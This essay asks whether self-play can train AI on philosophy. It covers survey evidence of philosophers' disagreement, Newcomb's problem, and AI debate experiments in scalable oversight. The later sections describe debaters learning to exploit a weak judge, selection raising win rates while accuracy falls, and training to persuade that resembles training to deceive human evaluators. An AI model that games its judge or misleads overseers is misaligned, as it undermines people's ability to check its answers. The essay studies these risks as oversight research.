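Someone who questions the rules of a philosophical argument is still doing philosophy, and may be doing it well, whereas someone who insists that knights should move like bishops is no longer playing chess. Williamson (2005) points out that even after philosophers have solved a problem, an ingenious colleague can challenge an assumption of the solution and still count as a philosopher.

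Logic is the closest thing philosophers have to shared rules, and they don't fully agree on it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 53.6% of the philosophers surveyed accept or lean towards classical logic, while 26.4% favour a non-classical one. About 12% think that some contradictions are true, so showing that one of them has contradicted herself doesn't necessarily settle the argument.

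Philosophers also disagree about what counts as evidence. About half think that philosophy based on intuitions is among the most useful kinds, and 29% reject it. So whether "but that's obviously wrong" counts as an objection depends on the opponent.

Assigning the burden of proof also more or less decides a philosophical argument. Suppose a sceptic says that you might be dreaming, so you don't know that you have hands. If you have to rule out the dream first, she wins, because any evidence you offer could be part of the dream. If she first has to give you a reason to think you are dreaming, she loses, because she doesn't have one. Nearly 80% of the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed reject scepticism about the external world, but when they were asked for the strongest response to it, no answer got more than 23%.

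An engineer could meet the first condition to the letter by having two copies of a language model take turns in a debate of ten turns, each at most 300 words long. These rules are fixed and a computer can enforce them, but they allow the models to say almost anything. They determine only the order, number and length of the speeches, whereas the rules of Go determine which stones a move captures and who has won.

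The engineer could also impose a logic, as Lorenzen did with his dialogues. Williamson, following J. L. Austin, observes that philosophy tends to progress by creating new disciplines, such as logic and formal semantics, whose practitioners tolerate less dissent. So perhaps philosophy lacks fixed rules partly because people stop calling a subject philosophy once they have agreed on its rules. But this doesn't show how to find rules for the subjects that are still part of philosophy.

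### Thought experiments and rollouts

A language model can write an objection in seconds, and working out the next position takes no effort because it is just the old transcript with the objection added.

In board games, a simulator lets a program find out what a move leads to. Philosophy's closest equivalent is probably the thought experiment. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Of the philosophers surveyed, 63.4% would turn the switch and 56.0% would not push the man.

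A thought experiment resembles a backgammon rollout in that the philosopher sets up a position to test an opinion. But in a rollout, the rules scored the finished games, so a play that TD-Gammon had overrated could turn out to lose. When a philosopher concludes that it would be wrong to push the man, nothing happens afterwards that could show her she was mistaken, because she gets the result from the same judgment she is testing. A program that trained on its own verdicts about imagined cases would be like a MuZero that used its own estimates in place of real results.

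Unlike the result of a rollout, these verdicts can also depend on the order in which cases are considered, which shouldn't matter. Bourget and Chalmers found that, among philosophers who picked a side, 89.2% would turn the switch when the two trolley questions came in one order, but only 77.5% when they came in the other. Their tables conflict about which order goes with which figure. According to their text, philosophers who wouldn't push the man were less willing to turn the switch if they had considered the footbridge first.

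This effect was unusually strong. The researchers also tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant order effects in any of them.

We could train a program to give the same verdict in both orders, and a computer could check that it did. Rewarding this consistency would remove some of the noise from its verdicts, but as in poker, noise is different from bias, and a perfectly consistent program can still be wrong every time. For example, a program that always turns the switch passes the test, and so does one that never turns it.

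### When is a debate over?

Debates about free will usually stop because people get tired or run out of time. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle a debate, perhaps after a few more rounds of finding and fixing flaws. He suspects that no fixed number of rounds may be enough to settle every philosophical problem.

Dai compares philosophy to an unusual kind of computer that may keep changing its answer. The computer counts as solving a problem if its answer eventually stops changing and is right, even if it never stops running.

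Suppose we ask such a machine whether some rule holds for every whole number. It writes down "yes" and starts testing 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it finds an exception, it changes its answer to "no". It changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one. But while the answer is "yes", nobody watching can tell whether it is final, because the next number might be an exception.

If philosophy works like this, philosophers may already have the right answer to some old question without being able to tell. That would be fine for philosophy, but it wouldn't work for training, which needs a result at a definite time.

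An engineer can stop every debate after ten turns, but then has to decide who is ahead. AlphaGo Zero also ended games early, by resigning, but its designers could check whether it was right to resign by letting some of those games continue to the end. We can't check our verdicts on debates about free will this way, because none of those debates has been finished.

A time limit also changes which arguments are effective. An objection that takes one sentence to state and three pages to answer is a nuisance in the first round, but it wins in the last round because the opponent has no time left to answer it.

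Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating some hidden state that changes how one does the other two. One could train a program to evaluate arguments and then search for the ones it rates highest, which is roughly AlphaZero's method without finished games to learn from. Dai thinks this might work well, but he doesn't see how we could be confident that it would. He thinks proposing and updating may be very hard to learn, because there are few examples of people proposing new ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state.

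### Does anyone lose an argument?

In a talk defending losers, the philosopher Aberdein (2015) considered arguments held in front of an audience, where whoever convinces the audience wins. He distinguished "real losers", who are wrong and deserve to lose, from "mere losers", who are right but lose anyway. He thinks philosophical arguments have real losers, such as the philosophers who argued against votes for women, though we tend to forget them once they have lost.

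One objection is that losing an argument can be good for the loser. An obituary of the philosopher Peter Lipton claimed that people nearly always enjoyed losing arguments to him and that the only winners were reason and truth. Aberdein replies that someone who gains more from an argument than he loses has still lost it.

That seems right about the word "lose", but self-play depends on the payoffs. If two people both want to end up with true beliefs, the one who gives up a false belief gains something and the other is no worse off, so the game isn't zero-sum even if we call the first person the loser.

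Aberdein discusses an example by Daniel Cohen that shows a difference between chess and philosophy. In the final of a chess tournament, a grandmaster sees that his opponent is about to make a terrible move and whispers to her that she has a much better one. He may be a good person, but he has thrown the game. A philosopher who helps an opponent in this way hasn't thrown the argument. If the philosopher is wrong, he gives up only the chance of an undeserved win, which Aberdein thinks would be hollow.

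Self-play can work without opposed interests, as it did in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but philosophers have no shared score like Hanabi's. If we rewarded two copies of a language model for reaching agreement, they would learn to agree immediately.

Opposing interests are also easy to create. In many debating competitions, the organisers draw lots to decide which team argues for which side, and only one team can win. An engineer could do the same with two copies of a model. Their interests would then be opposed, but each copy would win by convincing the audience, which it could do without being right.

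Pfister's *What is a philosophical competition?* compares philosophy contests with football and notes that philosophy has no goals to score. Truth is an ideal that the contestants try to approach, so someone has to assess how well they argue. At the International Philosophy Olympiad, a jury marks students' essays for relevance, understanding of the topic, persuasiveness, coherence and originality. None of these criteria requires the conclusion to be true. The results of such contests can look odd later. Rousseau's essay on the origin of inequality didn't win the Academy of Dijon's 1754 contest, but it became one of the most famous works of political philosophy.

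Some teachers worry that contestants will care about winning and only pretend to care about truth. Pfister answers that a contest is properly philosophical only if the contestants also value the activity for its own sake, which he calls "striving play". This may well describe a good student, but it doesn't help much with a program, because self-play shapes the program through the reward. If we reward only winning, calling the contest philosophical doesn't change what the program is trained to do.

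### How much do philosophers disagree?

All the gaps so far stem from the lack of a result that can be scored automatically. If debates had one, we could tolerate vague rules and an arbitrary time limit. And if philosophers had a method for computing answers to their questions, we would expect them to have used it and to agree by now.

The best evidence on whether philosophers agree comes from two surveys. PhilPapers, an online database, ran the first in 2009 and reports that 3,226 people took part, including many students. The main results cover only the 931 respondents from 99 leading departments, a little under half of those invited. For the second survey, in 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone got the same 40 main questions. Each of 60 further questions went to a random sixth of the respondents and to anyone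 else who wanted to answer more.

These are some of the 2020 results. The percentages include people who only lean towards a view, and some people chose more than one answer.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 79.5% | It depends on minds, 6.6%; we can't know, 5.4% |
| Is there a God? | No, 66.9% | Yes, 18.9% |
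| Are there moral facts? | Yes, 62.1% | No, 26.1% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and determinism wouldn't rule it out, 59.2% | Yes, but determinism would rule it out, 18.8%; no, 11.2% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 51.9% | No, 32.1% |
| What is the basis of ethics? | Virtues, 37.0% | Duties, 32.1%; consequences, 30.6% |

The response rate was 23%, so the respondents may not be typical. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and area of specialisation, few results moved by more than three points. They admit that the questions and the respondents lean towards English-language, analytic philosophy. But a broader survey would be unlikely to find less disagreement.

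Asking specialists doesn't obviously help either. Among philosophers of religion who picked a side, 78% believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists may know the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject, and we can't determine which from the survey.

Views changed little between the two surveys. In comparable departments, the share who think that the mind is physical rose from 56.5% to 57.4%. At that rate it would take about 400 years to reach 90%, if the change isn't just noise. In one of the larger shifts, support for classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%. But non-classical logic gained less than two points, and most of the difference went to "other", partly because the 2020 form made it easier to choose several answers. Bourget and Chalmers found that most shifts among people who took both surveys were under 2%.

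### Why good arguments don't settle much

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers uses the 2009 results to argue that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy. His first premise is that philosophers have converged on answers to these questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. His second is that if philosophers haven't converged on answers, they haven't converged on the true answers either.

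A single survey can't establish the first premise, since convergence is a change over time. Chalmers says we would want surveys from 1809 and 1909, and similar ones for physics and chemistry. Instead he compares two lists of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900, and partly solved another seven. Philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison is crude, because Hilbert was choosing targets for researchers and Russell was writing an introduction, but the difference is large. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) also noted that philosophers have published more and more over the long term without converging on the big questions.

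Chalmers's explanation is that an opponent can nearly always deny one of the premises without paying much for it. Take three claims:

1. Earlier events determine everything we do.
2. If earlier events determine everything we do, nobody acts freely.
3. People sometimes act freely.

The three claims can't all be true. The first two imply that the third is false, and the last two imply that the first is false. Lean would accept both proofs. In the 2020 survey, the largest group in the table, at 59.2%, rejects the second claim. The 18.8% who think free will is real but incompatible with determinism have to reject the first, and the 11.2% who say we have no free will reject the third. All three groups can accept the same logic, because each can reject another group's conclusion and infer that one of its premises is false.

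Scientists can also save a theory by changing some other assumption, but after enough failed experiments their colleagues stop taking them seriously. Philosophers can usually keep defending their view. An argument against a view tends to produce a more sophisticated version of it, and Chalmers calls the usual outcome "sophisticated disagreement".

Training needs a result that a computer can work out without judging whose argument is good, and the surveys are strong evidence that philosophers have nothing like that for the big questions. Disagreement among philosophers doesn't show that these questions have no true answers, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it does. It also doesn't show that nobody knows the answers, since one person may have a perfectly good argument that everyone else unreasonably rejects.

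### Haven't philosophers solved anything?

Daniel Stoljar, a more optimistic philosopher, replies on OUPblog that we should distinguish topics from questions. Topics, such as the relation between mind and body, last for centuries, but the questions people ask about them change, partly because people answer some of those questions. If we look only at today's questions, we will find disagreement, as we would in any field.

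Stoljar gives two examples. In 1960 W. V. O. Quine asked how meaning is possible if behaviour must determine what our words mean and yet doesn't. If someone says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word might mean "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit", and his behaviour would be the same either way. According to Stoljar, philosophers now agree that meaning doesn't have to depend on behaviour alone, so they have solved Quine's problem.

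In the second example, philosophers in the 1960s asked how one historical event can cause another if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others worked out accounts with a looser link between causes and laws, and the problem went away.

Slezak (2018) objects in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in the 17th century. Chalmers does agree with Stoljar that philosophers have learned a great deal about smaller questions, such as which views conflict. Of the philosophers surveyed in 2020, 41.7% said that there has been a lot of philosophical progress, 46.6% said a little, and 3.8% said none.

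Stoljar may well be right about progress, but his examples don't give a program anything to train on. In both cases, a set of claims couldn't all be true, and philosophers eventually agreed on which one to drop. That agreement is our evidence that they solved the problem, and backgammon experts had the same kind of evidence for slotting. The agreement also took a long time to reach, whereas self-play needs millions of results quickly.

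### Conclusive refutations

Perhaps a program could learn from refutations instead, since it is often easier to show that a theory is false than that it is true. The philosopher David Lewis thought that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively. He named Kurt Gödel and Edmund Gettier as two people who may have done it.

In 1963, Gettier argued against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but it seems wrong to say that he knew it.

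Most philosophers accept this, and Chalmers lists it among the few points on which they have largely converged. But Gettier's refutation, one of the most famous in philosophy, has left many unconvinced. In the 2020 survey, 23.6% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards justified true belief as the analysis of knowledge. Some of them may have read that option as including an extra condition to deal with Gettier, although they could have chosen "other analysis" instead.

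Gödel's result is a theorem, so nobody can reasonably doubt it. He proved that if a consistent formal system covers basic arithmetic and has rules a computer could check, there is some statement of arithmetic it can neither prove nor disprove. This undermined the formalists' hope of capturing all of mathematics in one such system. But formalism was a philosophical view about what mathematics is, and as Chalmers notes, modified versions of it still have serious defenders.

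Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is another good candidate. Suppose three voters rank three options, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Then a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle like rock-paper-scissors. Arrow proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following:

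- handle every possible set of rankings;
- put A above B whenever every voter does;
- decide between A and B using only how the voters rank those two;
- avoid giving one voter all the power.

The theorem shows that no voting method can have all four features. A computer can check the proof, so a program could be rewarded for finding theorems like this one. But the theorem doesn't settle which feature to give up, which is what a philosopher of democracy would want to know. Lewis thought philosophical arguments generally work this way. They show what else we must accept if we keep a theory, and we still have to decide whether to keep it.

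### Could we reward counterexamples alone?

Suppose we rewarded a program only for finding counterexamples. This works well for claims like "every odd number above 1 is prime", where the program can answer "9" and a computer can check it. Gettier's case is meant to be a counterexample to the claim that knowledge is justified true belief. In it, Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. We can stipulate that his belief is true and describe his evidence in as much detail as we like, but the case is a counterexample only if his belief falls short of knowledge. We can't stipulate that without begging the question, and there is no rule for computing it.

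We could train a second model to predict what most philosophers would say about a case. The first program would then search for cases that this model labels "not knowledge". It would find some real counterexamples, but also cases that the model mislabels, much as the adversaries found positions that KataGo misjudged.

Even with a perfect checker, we would still need something to propose theories. If we rewarded a second program for proposing theories that survive the checker, it could produce the theory that knowledge is whatever people have when they know something. Nobody could refute that or learn anything from it. We would also have to reward theories for being informative, so we would need a way to measure how informative they are.

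A more serious proposer could repair the old theory after each refutation. Smith's belief rested on the false assumption that Jones would get the job, so perhaps knowledge is justified true belief that doesn't rest on a false assumption. This version survives Gettier's case, but philosophers have found other counterexamples to it, and other repairs. Chalmers compares the views that survive such refutations to a fractal, a shape with more detail at every scale, because each refutation removes only a small piece. A program could keep collecting rewards for refutations without ever establishing which of the big theories is true.

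### Newcomb's problem

Philosophy needs more than a clear score. In at least one famous problem, the score is as clear as in any game, and philosophers still disagree about what to do.

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor guessed which you would do. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it guessed that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it guessed that you would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, both for people who take only the closed box and for people who take both.

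People who take one box find the million 99% of the time, so on average they get

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

People who take both find it only 1% of the time, but always get the $1,000, so on average they get

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

The predictor doesn't even have to be very good. If it is right 51% of the time, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

We could turn this problem into a game for a program. The rules are fixed, each round is short and always ends, and a computer can count the money. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays many rounds, with the predictor equally accurate about either choice, will learn to take one box. But in the 2020 survey, 31.2% of philosophers favoured taking one box and 39.0% favoured taking both. Decision theorists, who study problems like this and can calculate the expected winnings, favour taking both more than other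 philosophers do.

Their reason is that the predictor has already made its guess, so your choice can't change what is in the closed box:

| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

You get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whichever column you are in. A friend who could see inside the closed box would tell you to take both, whatever she saw.

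Two-boxers agree that one-boxers end up richer, but deny that this shows one-boxing is the better choice, because the two groups faced different situations. If 10,000 people of each kind play, about 9,900 of the one-boxers face a full box, but only about 100 of the two-boxers do. Similarly, people who take heart medicine may die younger on average than people who don't, but that is no reason to stop taking it, because they were ill to begin with. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, thought that people like him never had a chance to choose the million. A two-boxer can even agree that it would be good to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes its guess, but she thinks it is too late once the boxes are in front of her.

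Poker researchers use a similar argument in AIVAT, a method that corrects scores for luck. If we subtract the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem in the same way, every one-boxer scores $0 and every two-boxer scores $1,000.

One-boxers will say that this correction is illegitimate because the chance of getting a full box in Newcomb's problem, unlike the chance of getting a heart in poker, depends on what kind of player you are. Subtracting it removes what makes one-boxing a good policy. Two-boxers reply that a choice should get credit only for what it causes, and that your choice doesn't cause the box to be full.

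Before we can train a program on Newcomb's problem, we have to decide whether to reward it for all the money it receives or only for the difference its choice makes. It will learn to take one box under the first reward and both boxes under the second. Samuel had to tell his checkers program whether having more pieces was good or bad, but he could get the answer from the rules of checkers. The rules of Newcomb's problem specify how much money each player gets, which one-boxers and two-boxers already agree on, so they don't settle which reward to use.

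## Can a judge's verdict replace the missing result?

If no rule can determine who won a philosophical argument, a person could decide instead, and a program could train on those decisions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed self-play of this kind, though not for philosophy in particular. They wanted a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to answer, or even to check. Their game goes like this:

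1. Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

In a debate, the judge's verdict is the final result, and the format provides fixed rules, a definite end and opposed interests. After training, the model no longer needs to debate and can give the answer it would have stated at the start.

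Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. Each looks for the one point that would change the judge's mind instead of listing everything there is to know about both places, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments.

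Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. A beginner can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but she can ask a second copy for its best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, continue until the game is over, and then count the score. In their view, AlphaZero is already a debate model, with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

But the beginner is a good judge of Go only because all she has to do is count the final score. If the two copies stopped playing after 100 moves and she had to say who was ahead, her verdict would be nearly worthless. A debate about free will always stops at a similar point, before anyone can determine the winner by counting.

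### How far can a weak judge reach?

Irving and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They replace the human judge with a program H that can only do quick calculations. ("Quick" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

If H has to answer a question q by itself, it can handle only easy questions. If Alice may show it a piece of evidence x, it can handle every question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" It may be hard to find the factors of a large number, for example, but it's easy to check them once Alice has supplied them. If Bob may then reply with y, the question becomes

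is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts?

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an extremely long time.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The first number is right, so the second must be wrong, and Bob challenges it. She splits the 11 into 6 up to 75 and 5 above, and he challenges the 5. After a few more rounds she has to claim that a single number is prime, say 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13 and rules for Bob. For the primes up to a billion, the same procedure takes about 30 rounds, and the judge still only has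 to do some additions and check one number.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power, and that the judge runs H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to get that far.

The bigger problem for philosophy is that the judge has to rely on her own opinion in the last round. In the example, she doesn't need one because the dispute shrinks to a fact she can check. Two copies of a model could also narrow a dispute about free will to a single premise, which might be quite useful. But she would still have to decide whether that premise is true, and no amount of narrowing would reduce that decision to a calculation.

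With human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the theorem doesn't establish. If the claim is true, a debater does best by telling the truth, and self-play should train it to do so. Irving and colleagues say that the claim has to be tested for each kind of question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two doubts about it: it might hold only for statements that are easy to check, and people might judge badly when the debaters are much better than them at persuasion. On the comparison with board games, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that any two-player zero-sum game can be seen as a debate about who wins it, but few problems come in that form.

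### Six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran a first test on handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image of a digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed to it. One debater had to name the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in all, and could only choose pixels in the pen stroke. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the debater naming the wrong digit could pick misleading ones.

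The table shows how often the judge got the digit right. In one version the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start, and in the other it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, any wrong digit wins | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

So debate helped a lot, especially when the liar couldn't change its claim. But the liar could still exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judge's mistakes were scattered over many digits when it saw random pixels, but in the debates they clustered on 8 and 9, because the liar could easily make a 5 look like an 8 or a 4 look like a 9. An honest debater could have disproved the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules didn't allow anyone to reveal blank spots. The liar exploited this gap in the rules,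 much as KataGo's adversaries did.

### Reading tests with known answers

Language models were too weak for real debates in 2018. By 2024 they were good enough, and several groups tested debate on multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. This setup simulates a future in which the debaters know much more than the judge.

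Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that language models judging a debate chose the right answer 76% of the time, and human judges 88%. Judges who had neither a debate nor the story the questions were about scored 48% and 60% respectively. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, as one would hope if truth has an advantage.

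Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only on the reading tasks, where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed. Two copies of a model arguing about free will have no text that is hidden from the judge, so the benefit seen on the reading tasks may not carry over to philosophy.

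Neither group trained its debaters by self-play, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debater was a fairly small model with 8 billion weights, and their judge was a version of GPT-4 that they had trained to predict human verdicts. In each debate, one copy of the debater defended the right answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech and then replied to the other's. Each copy's reward was the judge's confidence in its side.

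After this training, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often. The gain is small but very unlikely to be luck (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge's accuracy improved even though the reward never depended on which answer was correct. When the researchers trained a lone consultant to persuade the same judge, they found no such improvement.

Much of the benefit seems to come from hearing both sides. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two speeches by consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and a single consultant, but accuracy still didn't rise as the consultants became more skilled.

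The trained debaters also argued poorly at times. In one published transcript, a fully trained copy quotes a line from the story and then gets stuck repeating the same few words dozens of times.

In all three studies the researchers knew the right answers, which they needed to measure accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues didn't need those answers for the reward, so we could run the same training on philosophical questions, but we wouldn't know whether the judge was getting more or less accurate.

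### Picking the answer the judge likes best

A more recent experiment shows why that matters. The scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, writing on the forum LessWrong, points out that most published work on debate uses it to help a judge reach a verdict, and little uses it as a reward for training. Training runs are expensive, so the team used a cheaper substitute, best-of-N. A model writes N answers, the judge scores them, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the chosen answers shift towards whatever the judge rewards, as they would in training.

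Suppose a model writes 50 computer programs for a task, and the five that the judge likes best all look convincing but don't work. A random choice would land on one of these 10% of the time. If we draw ten of the 50 at random, allowing repeats, and keep the judge's favourite, the chance is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The judge hasn't got any worse. We have simply made its mistakes matter more.

The team tested this on programming tasks, visual puzzles and mathematical problems in Lean, all with answers a computer could check. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judges were weaker models. For each question, the debater wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost around $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

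When the team selected programs by the judge's score alone, the model won more often but was right less often. On the visual puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by 20 points, so a weak judge doesn't always mislead. Adding a critic reduced the loss of accuracy on the programming and Lean tasks. A rebuttal after the critique further improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean problems, where letting the model think for longer worked better than debate.

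The team then selected the best critiques as well as the best solutions, which is closer to self-play because both sides get stronger. Selecting the critiques made no significant difference. The team warns that the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and that its method can't detect small gains. Best-of-N also isn't training, since the model learns nothing from one question that it could use on the next. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that debate works because the copies compete.

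The team had test results for every program, so it could see accuracy falling while the win rate rose. In a debate about ethics, only the win rate would be visible, and its rise would look like steady progress.

### Can an algorithm judge philosophy?

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tried to automate the search for truth, including moral truth, without a human judge. They built ArgRank, an algorithm that scores debates, and trained a language model, DebateGPT, to get high scores from it.

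ArgRank rests on the idea that a position is reasonable if it hangs together and withstands attack. It works in four steps:

1. Treat each statement in the debate as a point in a network.
2. For every pair of statements, estimate how strongly one supports the other, from 0 (contradicts it) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (supports it). A language model does this, after training on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs that people have labelled.
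3. Run PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages. Each statement repeatedly passes its authority on to the others, giving more to those it supports more strongly, until the amounts settle down.
4. Average the authority of each side's statements. The side with the higher average is ahead.

Suppose Alice and Bob make two statements each. Alice makes the same point twice in different words, so her statements support each other at 0.9. Bob raises two unrelated objections, which are neutral towards each other at 0.5. Every statement contradicts those of the other side, at 0.1. The support for each of Alice's statements adds up to

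0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1,

and for each of Bob's to

0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7.

Because support is the same in both directions, authority ends up proportional to these totals. Alice gets 2.2 / 3.6, or about 61%, and wins only because she repeated herself. PageRank normally also gives every point a small fixed share, which would lower her share to about 58% without changing the winner.

To train DebateGPT, Bricman and colleagues took a language model that had learned from human text and had it write every side of its debates. They varied the number of sides and rounds at random, and added background facts that belonged to no side. ArgRank scored the debates, with badly formed statements getting zero, and they updated the model's weights to favour whatever had scored well. Then they discarded the debates and generated new ones with the updated model. This is self-play in the full sense, with an automatic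 score and no human debates to copy.

Bricman and colleagues acknowledge that their results were weak. They tested ArgRank on 35 debates, mostly written by ChatGPT, for which three members of the team had each picked a winner. ArgRank agreed with the majority 54% of the time, which is about chance. An older method agreed 80% of the time, but it required people to translate each debate into formal arguments and decide which premises were more credible, so people had already done much of the judging.

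The final version of DebateGPT beat the model it started from in 59% of 64 debates. With so few debates, luck alone typically moves that figure by about 6 points, so we can't be confident that training improved the model. If ArgRank also picked the winners of these debates, as it did in training, even a larger margin would be weak evidence of better arguments.

Step 2 is part of the trouble. Bricman and colleagues tested whether the models that estimate support could tell valid arguments from fallacies. One valid argument was: if the dog detects an intruder, it barks; it doesn't bark; so it hasn't detected an intruder. The matching fallacy was: if the dog detects an intruder, it barks; it hasn't detected one; so it doesn't bark. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the dog might be barking at a cat. Given one valid argument and one fallacy, the smallest model rated the valid one higher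 about 70% of the time, and the largest did so only 48% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the parts to make arguments with the same form but odd content, such as a dog that barks only when there is no intruder, every model did about as well as guessing. The models were apparently responding to whether the sentences sounded sensible rather than whether the conclusion followed.

A better model could perhaps fix this, but a more basic objection would remain even with a perfect scorer, because winning an argument is different from being right. Bricman and colleagues take this objection seriously. Someone who thinks her keys are on the ledge can go and look, but a debater without access to the ledge can only make its story consistent. A powerful enough machine could invent an entire consistent universe in which the keys are there.

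They try to close the gap by assuming that every falsehood has some coherent challenge, so a position with no possible challenger must be true. They show that this amounts to the principle of sufficient reason, an old claim that every truth has a reason. They argue that the principle is very hard to doubt, but admit that they haven't proved it. Even if it is true, the search for a challenger might never end.

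It seems fair to reply that philosophers have no result to check either, and that surviving objections is the only test their theories ever get. But philosophers at least try to weigh how good an objection is. ArgRank measures how well sentences fit together, so ten mutually supporting statements in favor of a flat earth would score well.

### What debaters learn about their judge

A debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not its argument is good. The verdict is a biased outcome of the kind described in the poker section, and playing more games doesn't correct it. Self-play makes the problem worse because the program searches for arguments that exploit the bias.

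Irving and colleagues admit that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Arnesen and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training on human approval can teach models to mislead their human evaluators when the tasks are complex.

When two equally persuasive copies of a model debate each other, some of the judge's biases can cancel out. If the judge likes confident speakers, for example, both copies will learn to sound confident and neither will gain an advantage, so the verdict may still depend on the arguments. The model's style becomes irritating, but this does little harm.

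A judge's verdict can't replace the missing result when the judge is biased towards a conclusion. If she finds it hard to believe that nobody acts freely, only the debater defending free will can benefit. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue for, so that nobody is forced to lie. But two copies of a model that know their judge would then both choose the answer she already believes, and they might have nothing left to argue about.

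Irving and colleagues call this belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one likes its conclusion. Their remedies include taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, and teaching judges to do better. A majority vote helps if the judges make different mistakes. The other two remedies require someone to know what good judging is. Specialists in philosophy disagree about the answers, so whoever picks the judges may also be deciding which answer wins.

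Self-play may need millions of debates, more than any person could judge. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest training a model to predict a human judge's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The debaters can then exploit the model's mistakes as well as the human's.

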